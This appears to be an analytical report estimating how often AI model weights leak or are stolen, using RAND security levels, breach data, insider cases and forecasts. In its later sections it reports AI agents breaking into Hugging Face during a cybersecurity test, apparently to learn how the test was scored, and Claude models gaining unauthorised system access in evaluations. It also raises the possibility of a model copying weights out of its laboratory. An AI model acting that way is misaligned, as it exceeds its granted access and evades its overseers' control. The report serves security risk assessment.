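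A leak rate applies only to models that their makers withhold. If a group trains 50 models, publishes 45 immediately and has one of the other five leak within a year, its rate for that year is 0.2 leaks per withheld model, whereas dividing by all 50 would give 0.02. There appears to be no count of how many misaligned models researchers publish, and papers are a poor guide because a group that releases its models has more reason to describe them in detail.

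### Copying a model by asking it questions

A rival can also get much of a model's value by *distillation*, which means training another model to imitate its answers. Distillation doesn't count as a leak, but it should reduce the demand for stolen weights because it is a cheap alternative to theft.

In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI say that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI extracted billions of tokens over millions of exchanges with American models. They say the extraction began in late 2024 or earlier, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. They call distillation the core of the companies' development strategy and say that it significantly shortened development and cut its cost.

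The advisory lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out. The agencies may have merged several campaigns into one list. The broader account does not depend on those dates, and it shows that six well-funded rivals put their effort into distillation when they wanted American capabilities.

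A rival has less reason to steal a model's weights if it can distill an imitation. As an invented example, suppose a leading model's weights are worth $100 million to a rival, and an attempt to steal them costs $10 million and succeeds 30 per cent of the time. The expected gain is 0.3 × 100 − 10, or $20 million. If the rival can have a distilled imitation worth $70 million whether or not it attempts the theft, the stolen weights would add only $30 million of value. The expected gain is then 0.3 × 30 − 10, a loss of $1 million, so a sensible rival would not attempt the theft.

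The calculation may be different for states. RAND points out that a state that has already built its tools and infrastructure pays far less for one more operation than the full cost suggests. If each attempt costs $2 million, the theft in the example is worth $7 million even to a state that already has the imitation. A state may also want something distillation can't supply, such as an exact copy of the model whose internals it can study.

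Distillation works only on a model that outsiders can query, so it cannot substitute for stealing one that a laboratory keeps to itself, which includes most misaligned research models made from secret base models. Distillation could also do less to reduce theft if the defences against it work. NSA, CISA and FBI advise companies to detect suspicious accounts, subtly alter the answers those accounts receive, and share what they learn with each other. If that makes imitations worse, stolen weights become relatively more attractive. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted that an earlier American plan would worry China's laboratories much, so distillation probably remains a cheap substitute for now.

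The advisory therefore supports a lower estimate of how likely commercial rivals are to steal models that customers can use. It gives little reason to lower the estimate for states, and none for opportunists, who weren't weighing the alternatives anyway.

### Five classes of attacker

RAND's 2024 report gives the standard vocabulary for the other half of the problem, the chance that an attempt succeeds. It groups attackers by the resources behind a single operation and defines a *security level* for each group:

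| Attacker | People and time | Budget | Level meant to stop them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | SL1 |
| Professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | SL2 |
| Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | SL3 |
| Leading state groups on standard operations | 100 people, one year | Up to $10 million | SL4 |
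| The most capable states on top priorities | 1,000 people, several years | Up to $1 billion | SL5 |

Insiders are in the same row as crime syndicates, even though insiders have far less money, because they start with access and RAND judged that stopping either group takes a similar investment.

Each of RAND's security levels adds measures to those below it. SL1 is ordinary good practice, such as a second login step and a record of who opened what. At SL2, the organisation keeps weights only on servers and tracks every copy on its network. RAND warns that SL2 does not address insiders, who are among the biggest risks to a system secured only to that level. At SL3, even authorised staff can reach the weights only through software designed to make copying difficult. SL4 builds critical protections into hardware, including limits on how fast data can leave. SL5 keeps weights on a completely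 isolated network except when they are in use for customers. RAND wrote in 2024 that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible".

RAND's security levels don't give probabilities. An SL3 system can "likely thwart" crime syndicates and insiders, but RAND doesn't put a number on "likely". Its experts agreed about SL1 and SL2 but differed widely about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. A laboratory's level can justify raising or lowering a rate borrowed from source-code leaks or data breaches, but how far to move it is a judgement.

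One strong defence rarely justifies a large reduction in the estimated odds of a leak, because many of RAND's 38 attack methods are separate paths to the same file. Suppose a checkpoint faces a 1 per cent yearly risk from each of four independent paths, or about 4 per cent in all. Closing one path completely still leaves about 3 per cent. RAND gives the example of a well-guarded system with a spare copy of the weights stored somewhere less secure, which a thief can take without facing the main defences. For the same reason, a laboratory can claim only limited credit for capping egress.

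### Why source code is harder to lock away

The borrowed rates of 0.01 to 0.14 per firm-year come from source-code thefts. The main reason to think they are too high for model weights is that a developer can keep its weights in a few guarded places, which it can't do with its code.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues contrast model weights with algorithmic insights, which exist in source code, documents, messages and people's heads, and which somebody can give away in a short conversation. Six of the 44 attack methods they list are specific to insights, such as reading a colleague's screen or drawing a secret out of someone in conversation. They cite the rule that weights stay on servers and off laptops, which removes whole categories of attack, but they doubt that a developer could isolate its insights completely. They accept that an organisation might reasonably aim for security level 4 for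 its weights and only level 2 for its insights.

Source code falls somewhere between the two. Like weights, it consists of files, but engineers need constant access to it. RAND observes that most uses of a model do not require free access to the full weights, so a developer can let staff query the model or run approved experiments on it without letting them copy the weights.

The size of the reduction depends on how many people can still access the weights. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights can't be secure unless a company cuts that number aggressively, perhaps to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. For the forecast, Dean assumed that about 1,000 people at a leading laboratory have access. If 3,000 engineers can read a company's source code and the risk is proportional to the number of people with access, then restricting the weights to 1,000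 people cuts the risk to a third, and restricting them to 30 cuts it to a hundredth. Proportionality is a fair assumption for insiders and for thieves who use an employee's stolen login, but not for an intruder who takes over an administrator's account, which may give access to everything.

Two things work against the reduction in leak risk from centralised storage. A model in use has to be stored on many machines at once, often in data centres that belong to other companies, so even centralised weights can have copies in several buildings. Thieves may also try harder to steal weights than code, because a stolen model works immediately.

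The case for assuming a lower theft rate for models than for code is weakest for small research models. Researchers often keep them on whatever machine is convenient, and RAND's measures for research environments focus on work with large models. A misaligned model in a shared folder beside the group's code is probably as likely to be stolen as the code.

### How well the laboratories guard their weights

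No public audit appears to place any laboratory on RAND's scale. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, which reflects one commentator's reading of public documents, puts the leading companies at roughly SL3 in 2026, enough to stop criminals and insiders but not states. The article credits Anthropic with some measures closer to SL4, including a rule that only approved programs may run, but notes that the company enforces its limits on outgoing data through the network, whereas SL4 requires enforcement through hardware.

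Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* does not give a RAND level for the company's own systems. The company's stated goal is to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", though it says it cannot guarantee any particular effectiveness against future attackers. In May 2026 Anthropic was sceptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototype isolated networks and planned to run some models in isolation soon. A broad programme to harden its internal systems has a target date of July 2027, which implies that Anthropic thinks much still needs fixing.

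Other published security levels are also aims. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the company's safety policy, reports that the policy names SL4 in its advice to the industry and recommends guarding against insiders up to and including the chief executive. Google DeepMind recommends levels from SL2 to SL4, depending on what a model can do. These recommendations show what security a company thinks it will need, but they are very little evidence of the security it already has.

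Recent incidents give mixed evidence. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to obtain a key, then used Anthropic's models outside their assigned work. This access remained possible for several weeks and included Mythos Preview for about two of them. This is probably the vendor incident that Anthropic was investigating in April. Anthropic learned of the access from an outside tip, which is a poor sign for its monitoring, but it shut off the access within 90 minutes of the tip, and nobody took model weights.

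If the leading laboratories are at SL3, the borrowed rate should be lower for criminals and insiders but unchanged for states. Better defences also change which thefts the public hears about. Suppose criminals make nine attempts for every one by a state, and that with weak defences every attempt succeeds. If a laboratory then improves enough to stop 90 per cent of the criminals' attempts but only 10 per cent of the states', each group succeeds an average of 0.9 times. Total thefts fall by 82 per cent, but states' share of them rises from a tenth to a half, and states rarely announce what they take. A clean public record is therefore weaker evidence that nothing was stolen at a well-defended laboratory than at a careless one.

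### University groups and small laboratories

There seems to be no comparable assessment of university groups, so the best available test is to compare an ordinary group with RAND's lists. SL2 calls for guarded data centres, outside security reviews, monitoring of every copy of the weights and qualified security staff who are always available. A dozen researchers on a shared university cluster are unlikely to have all of that. They could meet much of SL1 by using a reputable cloud provider, since RAND notes that modern platforms have many built-in protections. But RAND considers SL1 insufficient against all but the most trivial attackers.

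University groups also have visitors, staff on short contracts, and students who leave every year, so their access lists quickly go out of date. But few outsiders know what such a group has on its servers.

The leak rate depends on the gap between a developer's defences and the attackers it actually faces. A laboratory at SL3 that a major state has made a top priority may be in more danger than a university group at SL1 that nobody has heard of. But the university group is safe only while it stays uninteresting to attackers, and one widely shared article about its "evil" model could end that within a day, whereas good defences would remain in place after such publicity.

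A large company may not give its misaligned models its best protection. *Closing the AI Security Gap* warns that some internal models, including variants made for safety research, might never undergo the tests that would trigger stricter security. The company's reputation for security is therefore weak evidence of how well such a model is protected. To judge that, one would have to know where the checkpoint is, who can read it and how many copies exist.

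### More holders, more chances

Each organisation that holds a copy adds its own risk, and these risks combine in the same way as those of individual employees. If each holder independently has a 2 per cent yearly chance of leaking the file, the yearly chance of at least one leak is 18 per cent with ten holders (1 − 0.98^10) and 55 per cent with forty. Anthropic offered Mythos Preview to about 40 companies as a service that it ran itself. If it had sent them all the weights, and each company had carried that 2 per cent risk, a leak within a year would have been more likely than not.

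Holders are rarely fully independent. One intruder could steal the copies of ten laboratories that use the same cloud provider. In the extreme case, where every leak comes from that shared weakness, the chance of any leak stays at 2 per cent, but a leak would expose all ten copies. If one leaked copy is enough to cause the harm, shared storage can be safer than ten separate stores of the same quality. A single strong store run by the original developer, which the others use remotely, would be safer still.

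Holders also differ in how secure they are. If nine holders each have a 1 per cent yearly risk of a leak and the tenth, a small group with poor security, has a 10 per cent risk, the chance of at least one leak in a year is about 18 per cent. Without the tenth holder, the chance falls to less than 9 per cent. A developer that shares a dangerous checkpoint therefore reduces the risk more by refusing one careless partner than by getting modest improvements from the other nine.

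A model that ten organisations each hold for a year adds ten lab-years of exposure. A leak rate based on developers that did not share their weights will badly understate that model's risk if analysts apply it only once, rather than once for each organisation.

### Intrusions by AI agents

All the borrowed rates come from years when people did most of the hacking, but AI agents have begun to do it too. When Hugging Face disclosed the July 2026 intrusion by AI agents, it had records of more than 17,000 events from the attack but did not yet know whose model the agents were using.

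*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), by the independent evaluator METR, identified the intruders as OpenAI's own agents, which were taking part in a cybersecurity test. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored. No person had chosen Hugging Face as a target, so a forecast that starts from which states, rivals, criminals or hobbyists might want a checkpoint will miss attackers of this kind.

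Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during evaluations, and a fourth in which a Claude model took unauthorised actions online during testing by the UK AI Security Institute. In all four, the testers had deliberately turned off the safeguards against hacking. The incidents show what current models can do, but not how often criminals use them that way.

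Anthropic's September threat report (2026) covers misuse of its models, including by criminals and spies, between December 2025 and August 2026. It concludes that AI lets attackers work faster and against more targets with fewer resources. NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* (2026) reports that intelligence agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned in a joint statement in June that advanced models might be able to overwhelm the defences of governments and businesses within months.

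Access controls and low attacker interest are the main reasons to estimate a lower leak rate for model checkpoints than for source code or other data, and cheaper attacks would weaken both. RAND sorts attackers by staff and budget, so if AI can do the work of several professionals, a lone criminal moves up a class and may get past a system built to stop him. Low interest would also protect models less, because attackers who spend almost nothing per attempt can search thousands of small organisations instead of picking only valuable targets. University groups stand to lose the most protection because they have relied on being too obscure to attack.

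Defenders benefit from AI too. Hugging Face's own AI tools flagged the intrusion, and its analysts used others to reconstruct it in hours, which would normally have taken days. They first tried commercial models, whose safeguards blocked the attack records, so they had to switch to an open model they ran themselves.

Nobody yet knows the net effect of these gains. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that the time from discovering a software flaw to confirming a way to exploit it has fallen from 9.7 months in 2022 to ten hours. That is about 700 times faster, but nothing suggests that thefts have increased nearly as much. If, for example, AI tripled the number of attempts and better detection cut each one's chance of success by a third, thefts would double.

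A doubling of the theft rate would take years to show in the records. At 0.07 source-code thefts per firm-year, the seven very large American companies counted earlier would suffer about 2.5 thefts in five years, compared with about five at twice that rate. Chance alone could easily account for the difference.

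## What leak rate the evidence gives: a worked estimate

Breach statistics, the known leaks and the insider cases can each be used to estimate a yearly leak rate for model weights. The three estimates use different records, so comparing them partly tests each one. But each estimate needs at least one input that nobody has measured, such as the share of intruders who reach the weights.

The results below are expected leaks per lab-year. An expected 0.06 leaks means a 6 per cent chance of at least one leak in a year, and 0.25 means a 22 per cent chance.

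### From breaches to weights

The simplest route starts with the Cyentia Institute's estimate that an information-sector firm has an 8.4 per cent chance of a security incident in a year. Assume that one incident in twenty ends with somebody copying the weights. Then

0.084 × 0.05 = 0.0042

which is 0.4 per cent a year, or one leak in about 240 lab-years.

The 5 per cent is a guess, and probably high. Verizon's figures imply that about 6.5 per cent of information-sector incidents end in a theft of trade secrets, so 5 per cent would be right only if about three in four of those thefts included the weights. If one in ten did, as assumed earlier, the leak rate falls to 0.05 per cent.

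Dean also arrives at 5 per cent, but by a different method. His forecast turns RAND's security levels into probabilities by requiring a 95 per cent chance of stopping an attempt to steal a leading model in under two months. A company that only just reached his third level would therefore lose its weights in one in twenty serious attempts by a crime syndicate. The match with Cyentia's figure is mostly a coincidence, because few of the incidents in Cyentia's data are attempts on anything like model weights, and some are system failures that involve no thief.

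The 8.4 per cent figure may be too low for the best-known laboratories, because large companies have more incidents. Cyentia's multiplier for firms with revenue of $10 billion to $100 billion gives about 23 per cent a year, which raises the leak rate to 1.2 per cent. The 23 per cent looks reasonable for OpenAI, which has had two known intrusions in four years. A hacker got into its internal messaging in 2023, and CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) reports a break-in by three security researchers in India, who were not criminals.

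Both results still carry the two biases in Cyentia's figures, which leave out firms with no recorded incident and thefts that nobody reported.

### Counting leaks at four laboratories

The second estimate uses only the records of Meta, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. From 2023 to 2026 they account for 16 lab-years, treating December 2026 as complete. None of the four had publicly disclosed a theft of its weights by early December 2026. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 3 ÷ 16, or 0.19 thefts per lab-year, which is a 17 per cent chance of at least one theft at a given lab in a year. A true rate of 0.1 per cent would also fit this record.

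That count of zero leaves out LLaMA, which probably leaked through an approved recipient. Under the broader definition of a leak, LLaMA counts, and the rate becomes 1 ÷ 16, or about 6 per cent. Other reasonable choices give other answers:

| What counts | Organisations | Leaks | Lab-years | Leaks per lab-year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft from the holder's own systems | The four laboratories | 0 | 16 | None observed | 0 to 0.19 |
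| Theft, or a recipient passing on a gated copy | The same four | 1 | 16 | 0.06 | 0.002 to 0.35 |
| The same, plus copies that came out just before a planned release | The same four | 2 | 16 | 0.13 | 0.02 to 0.45 |
| Theft, or a recipient passing on a gated copy | The four plus Mistral and Fireworks AI | 3 | About 24 | 0.13 | 0.03 to 0.37 |
| Theft, or a recipient passing on a gated copy | 40 organisations (hypothetical) | 3 | 160 | 0.02 | 0.004 to 0.05 |

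The second leak in the third row is the early copy of Llama 3.1. The fourth row adds Miqu and the Fireworks intrusion, but Mistral and Fireworks are on the list because they had leaks. The last row corrects for this bias by assuming that 40 organisations held unreleased weights throughout the period and that all their leaks are publicly known. Nobody has a list of such organisations, and the true number could be well above 40, which would lower the rate further. However, leaks from obscure companies are also the easiest to miss.

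Fireworks, which according to Greig dates from 2022, counts here as one organisation with one leak in four lab-years. One could instead count each of its more than 10,000 customers as a holder. 杨 writes that the intruder reached the unfinished weights of only a few of them. If "a few" means five, the rate for 2026 would be 0.05 per cent per customer. This rate is more useful to a customer choosing a host, but many of those customers may never have stored weights there, so it may understate the risk to those who did.

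#### If half of thefts stay hidden

If only half of all leaks become public, a quick correction is to double every rate in the table except LLaMA's. Doubling LLaMA's rate, from 6 per cent to 12.5, would be wrong because somebody posted the files on a public forum within days.

The correction applies to thefts. If half of them become public, the upper limit rises from 0.19 to 0.375 per lab-year. If only one in ten does, it rises to 1.9, so the clean record would be compatible with nearly two thefts a year at every laboratory. A clean record is therefore weak evidence when most thefts are hidden, whether or not the true rate is that high.

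One half may be optimistic for thefts by states. In a January 2025 poll that Dean cites, ten participants at a security workshop gave a 46.9 per cent chance that, if a state stole leading weights from the United States in 2027, the American government would find out within a month. The government might find out later, but it might also keep the theft secret.

#### Adding a starting guess

A ceiling is hard to use in a decision, so it helps to combine the clean record with a rate from elsewhere, as in the earlier example of the lifts. Seven very large American companies had about 0.07 known source-code thefts per firm-year, or roughly one in 14. Treat that as a starting guess worth 14 lab-years of experience with weights, then add the 16 lab-years without a theft:

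1 ÷ (14 + 16) = 0.033

If only half of thefts become public, the clean record should count for only half as many lab-years, because each year had half the chance of revealing a theft. The estimate becomes 1 ÷ (14 + 8), or 0.045. If one in ten becomes public, it is 0.064. So the range is 3 to 6 per cent a year, and it is that narrow only because the estimate depends heavily on the starting guess. Someone who thinks weights are ten times harder to steal than source code would start with one theft in 140 lab-years and end up at about 0.6 per cent.

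### Counting people with access

The third route multiplies the number of people who can copy the weights by the chance that any given person does so in a year. Dean assumes around 1,000 employees at a company like OpenAI or Anthropic work with the weights.

The low per-person rate is the 0.002 per cent a year derived earlier from the theft at Google, assuming that one such theft in ten includes weights. The high rate starts from Dean's figure of 0.5 per cent of staff compromised at any moment. If each compromised person stays for two years, 0.25 per cent of staff are newly compromised each year. If one in ten of those gets the weights out, the rate is 0.025 per cent a year.

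| Yearly chance per person | 1,000 people with access | 30 people with access |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002% (low) | 0.02 leaks a year | 0.0006 |
| 0.025% (high) | 0.25 leaks a year | 0.0075 |

The same ten poll participants also estimated a 51 per cent chance that a US government project with 200 top AI researchers would contain at least one foreign spy or coerced person, even after screening. If each researcher carries the same independent risk *p*, then 1 − (1 − *p*)^200 = 0.51, so *p* is about 0.36 per cent. That is close to the 0.5 per cent, but Dean used this poll to build his forecast, so the two figures are not independent.

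The clean record is a better test of the high rate. At 0.25 leaks a year, the four laboratories would have lost weights to insiders about four times in 16 lab-years. If half of such thefts became public, the chance of hearing about none of them would be 14 per cent. If one in ten did, the chance would be 67 per cent. Laboratories can miss insider thefts, as Google missed one for nineteen months, but the high rate is hard to accept unless they miss or conceal most of them.

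The calculations from breaches and access lists mostly cover different leaks. Insiders account for only 3 per cent of the breaches in Verizon's data, so the first calculation misses most insider leaks, while the third leaves out everyone without a staff account. It therefore makes more sense to add the two results than to average them, and then to check the total against the count at the four laboratories.

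### A frontier checkpoint at a large laboratory

Take a model with a trillion parameters at a laboratory with revenue above $10 billion, and assume that the laboratory gives no copy to anyone else. Its expected leaks per year are

(0.23 × 0.05 × 0.74) ÷ 0.5 + 1,000 × 0.00004 + 0.002

The first part covers intruders. The chance of an incident is 23 per cent, and an assumed 5 per cent of incidents reach the weights. The thief then has a 74 per cent chance of finishing the copy. That figure is the earlier result for a quarter-sized copy, with transfers limited to 1 MB a second and a 5 per cent daily chance of detection. Dividing by 0.5 assumes that half of these thefts become public.

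The second part covers insiders. It uses the low per-person rate, doubled to 0.004 per cent on the same assumption about publicity. The last part covers accidental publication. Its assumed rate is a tenth of the source-code rate, because the weights should never pass through the company's publishing tools.

The three parts come to 0.017, 0.040 and 0.002, which add up to 0.059, or about a 6 per cent chance of theft per laboratory per year. At that rate, we would expect about 0.9 thefts across four laboratories in 16 lab-years. If half of all thefts became public, there would be a 63 per cent chance of no publicly known theft in that time. The absence of a known theft is therefore consistent with this estimate, but also with a rate ten times lower.

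It happens to equal the rate from counting LLaMA. The agreement means nothing, since LLaMA leaked through a recipient and this checkpoint has none.

Changing one input at a time shows where the estimate is weakest:

| Input | Value used | Range tried | Expected leaks a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of incidents that reach the weights | 5% | 1% to 20% | 0.045 to 0.11 |
| Chance that the thief finishes copying | 0.74 | 0.05 to 1 | 0.043 to 0.065 |
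| Share of intruders' thefts that become public | One half | All to one in ten | 0.05 to 0.13 |
| People who can copy the weights | 1,000 | 30 to 2,000 | 0.02 to 0.10 |
| Yearly chance per person | 0.004% | 0.002% to 0.025% | 0.04 to 0.27 |

The per-person rate affects the estimate most, and it comes from a single theft at Google and a guess about spies. The number of people with access has the next largest effect, and the laboratory can control it. Cutting access from 1,000 people to 30 reduces the estimate by about two thirds. A much tighter limit on outgoing data, which makes the intruder's task fifteen times harder, reduces it by only about a quarter because most of the estimated risk is from insiders. A laboratory that already had few people with access would gain more from the tighter limit.

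#### Whether security levels justify a discount

The estimate makes no separate reduction for the laboratory's access controls. Recent reporting suggests this is right, at least for the most capable attackers. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, relays a Financial Times report that security assessments place OpenAI and Anthropic at or below the third of RAND's five security levels. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied their security, told the newspaper that neither company fully meets the third level.

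Anthropic disputes the newspaper's description of the assessments, saying that RAND carried them out without access to the company's internal systems (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). The complaint about precision is fair, but Anthropic's own August risk report gives a similar picture. It lists as "out of scope" for the company's current safeguards both sophisticated insiders and nation-states that use chains of previously unknown flaws, and it says that no frontier developer meets the standard of protecting against them.

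States are also the attackers most likely to be missing from the breach data, and the formula covers them only through the correction for publicity. A rough separate estimate shows how much could be missing. In Dean's summary of RAND's scale, leading state groups carry out more than 100 standard operations a year worldwide. If one in a hundred targets the weights of one of the four laboratories, and half of those attempts succeed, there would be 0.5 thefts a year, or 0.125 per laboratory, twice the whole estimate above. If only one in a thousand does, the extra risk is about 1 per cent a year for each laboratory. Nobody outside the intelligence services knows which fraction is closer to the truth, and the services probably have incomplete knowledge too.

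### A misaligned model at ten universities

Suppose that researchers build a deliberately misaligned model with 14 billion parameters and share it, so that ten university groups each hold a copy. The file is about 28 GB. An intruder could copy it in under four minutes over a connection of 1 gigabit a second, or in about eight hours under a limit of 1 MB a second, so the file's size is no reason to lower the estimated leak rate.

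Education has the highest incident rate of any sector in the Cyentia Institute's appendix, at 1.6 times the median. That works out at roughly 15 per cent a year for each university. Most incidents on a campus have nothing to do with one group's server, and few intruders would be looking for the model, so assume that 1 per cent of them reach it. This is where the low interest of attackers enters the calculation. Each group's expected leaks per year are then

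(0.149 × 0.01) ÷ 0.5 + 0.01 + 0.002 = 0.015

The 0.002 covers mistakes, assuming each group uploads the checkpoint four times a year and chooses the wrong setting once in 2,000 uploads. The 0.01 is the chance that somebody in the group passes the file on, and is the least certain number in the sum.

The per-person rate from Google would make that chance far smaller, about 0.05 per cent a year for a dozen people, but that rate describes employees who steal to advance their careers. Recipients may pass on a file for other reasons, such as to help a friend, to show off, or because they think the restriction is silly. An employee of one of Mistral's few early customers leaked Miqu within four months, while the four organisations that received GPT-2 in 2019 seem to have kept it to themselves. If those two cases involved ten recipients, the leak rate would be 10 per cent per recipient. That is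 surely too high, because Miqu is famous only because it leaked. One per cent is a compromise between the two figures, and no better evidence supports it.

Ten groups would together have an expected 0.15 leaks a year, or a 14 per cent chance of at least one. If the groups keep their copies for three years, the chance rises to 36 per cent.

| Input | Value used | Range tried | Expected leaks a year, all groups |
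|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a group passes the file on | 1% | 0.1% to 10% | 0.06 to 1.05 |
| Share of campus incidents that reach the file | 1% | 0.1% to 10% | 0.12 to 0.42 |
| Share of intruders' thefts that become public | One half | All to one in ten | 0.13 to 0.27 |
| Chance that a group publishes it by mistake | 0.2% | 0.02% to 1.2% | 0.13 to 0.25 |
| Number of groups with a copy | 10 | 1 to 20 | 0.015 to 0.30 |

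On these inputs, the university model is more than twice as likely to leak as the frontier model, although far fewer people want it. But this ranking depends on the assumed chance of passing the file on. If that chance is 0.1 per cent, the university total falls to 0.06, the same as the laboratory's.

The comparison between ways of sharing the model is more robust. Suppose one university keeps the only copy and the other nine send it their experiments to run. The nine then have no file to pass on, and attackers have only one server to break into. If the host's own dozen researchers leak at the Google rate, the expected number of leaks falls to about 0.0055 a year, less than a twenty-fifth of the original total. The exact factor depends on the guesses, but one copy has to be safer than ten of the same kind unless the host is very careless. The other nine groups would lose some freedom to examine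 the model's internals, which may be why they wanted it.

### What forecasters expect

Several groups of forecasters have answered related questions, and their estimates look much higher than 6 per cent a year. Much of the difference arises because most of the questions cover several laboratories at once, and some cover several years.

At a security workshop in Berkeley in November 2024, organisers asked whether a state would "most likely" steal frontier weights from a US company before 2030. Of the 27 people who answered, 21 agreed, four were neutral and two disagreed, according to Dean. So 78 per cent thought a theft likely, which doesn't mean that the chance of a theft is 78 per cent. People who attend a workshop on AI security may also be more worried than other specialists.

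The answers still imply a minimum rate. Anyone who thinks a theft "most likely" presumably puts its probability above 50 per cent. Four laboratories accumulate about 20 lab-years over the roughly five years to 2030. An even chance of at least one theft requires 0.69 expected thefts, because 1 − e^(−0.69) is about one half. Dividing by 20 gives 0.035 thefts per lab-year. For a participant with ten companies in mind, the minimum would be only 0.014. Those who agreed could have believed in a much higher rate.

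Metaculus' *Forecast 2025 With Future Perfect*, a set of questions on a forecasting site, included a broader question on whether weights would be "stolen or leaked" from any frontier laboratory before 2030. The estimate of 0.059 per lab-year for a frontier checkpoint would give a 69 per cent chance over the same 20 lab-years. The rate could easily be wrong by a factor of three, and the Metaculus forecasts are little help in checking it because only six people had made one by December 2024.

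#### A market on disclosed thefts

Manifold's *Will a major AI lab announce that the weights of one of...* is a play-money prediction market. It resolves to yes if Meta, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic discloses, before 2027, a cyberattack in which it believes somebody stole its proprietary weights. The attack must have happened after the market opened. In May 2026 the price implied a 41 per cent chance.

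Some differences between the market's probability and a leak rate push the probability up, and others push it down. It covers four companies, which raises it. It excludes thefts that nobody notices or that the company keeps quiet, which lowers it. An employee who walks out with a drive might not count as a cyberattack, and the LLaMA leak would probably not have counted either. A theft that a company disclosed late could still count if it happened after the market opened.

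The remaining seven months amounted to about 2.3 lab-years across the four companies. A 41 per cent chance of a disclosed theft in that time implies a rate of 0.23 per lab-year, ignoring late disclosures. That is above the ceiling of 0.19 that the rule of three gives for the past four years. Assuming half of thefts become public, the intruder part of the frontier estimate would give only a 2 per cent chance over the same seven months, or about 6 per cent with insiders included.

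The traders may have expected AI hacking to get much worse, which the historical record would not show. A simpler explanation is that hardly anyone was trading. One order for 78 units of play money moved the price from 43.3 to 39.6 per cent, so the price deserves little weight. The account that placed the order, marked as a bot, had calculated a chance of 18 per cent. A second bot put it at about 25 per cent, arguing that companies have strong reasons to play down such thefts.

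The May price is also out of date. Only about 0.28 lab-years remained on 5 December, so even if the traders had the rate right, the chance of a disclosure in that time would be about 6 per cent.

#### One incident with a separate forecast

OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. In September, 14 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will it be confirmed before 2027 that the "swarm" in the July...* gave a 7 per cent chance of confirmation that the agents had also taken some of OpenAI's own weights. The possibility was worth asking about because the agents had already got past some of OpenAI's defences. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that they used at least three previously unknown security flaws across the two companies' systems.

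We can't turn the probability for one incident into a yearly rate without knowing how often such incidents happen. But it does show a gap in the frontier estimate, which covers intruders, staff and mistakes but not a model that copies weights out of the laboratory. If each such incident carried a 7 per cent risk and every laboratory had one a year, including them would more than double the total. One incident per laboratory every ten years would add less than 1 percentage point a year.
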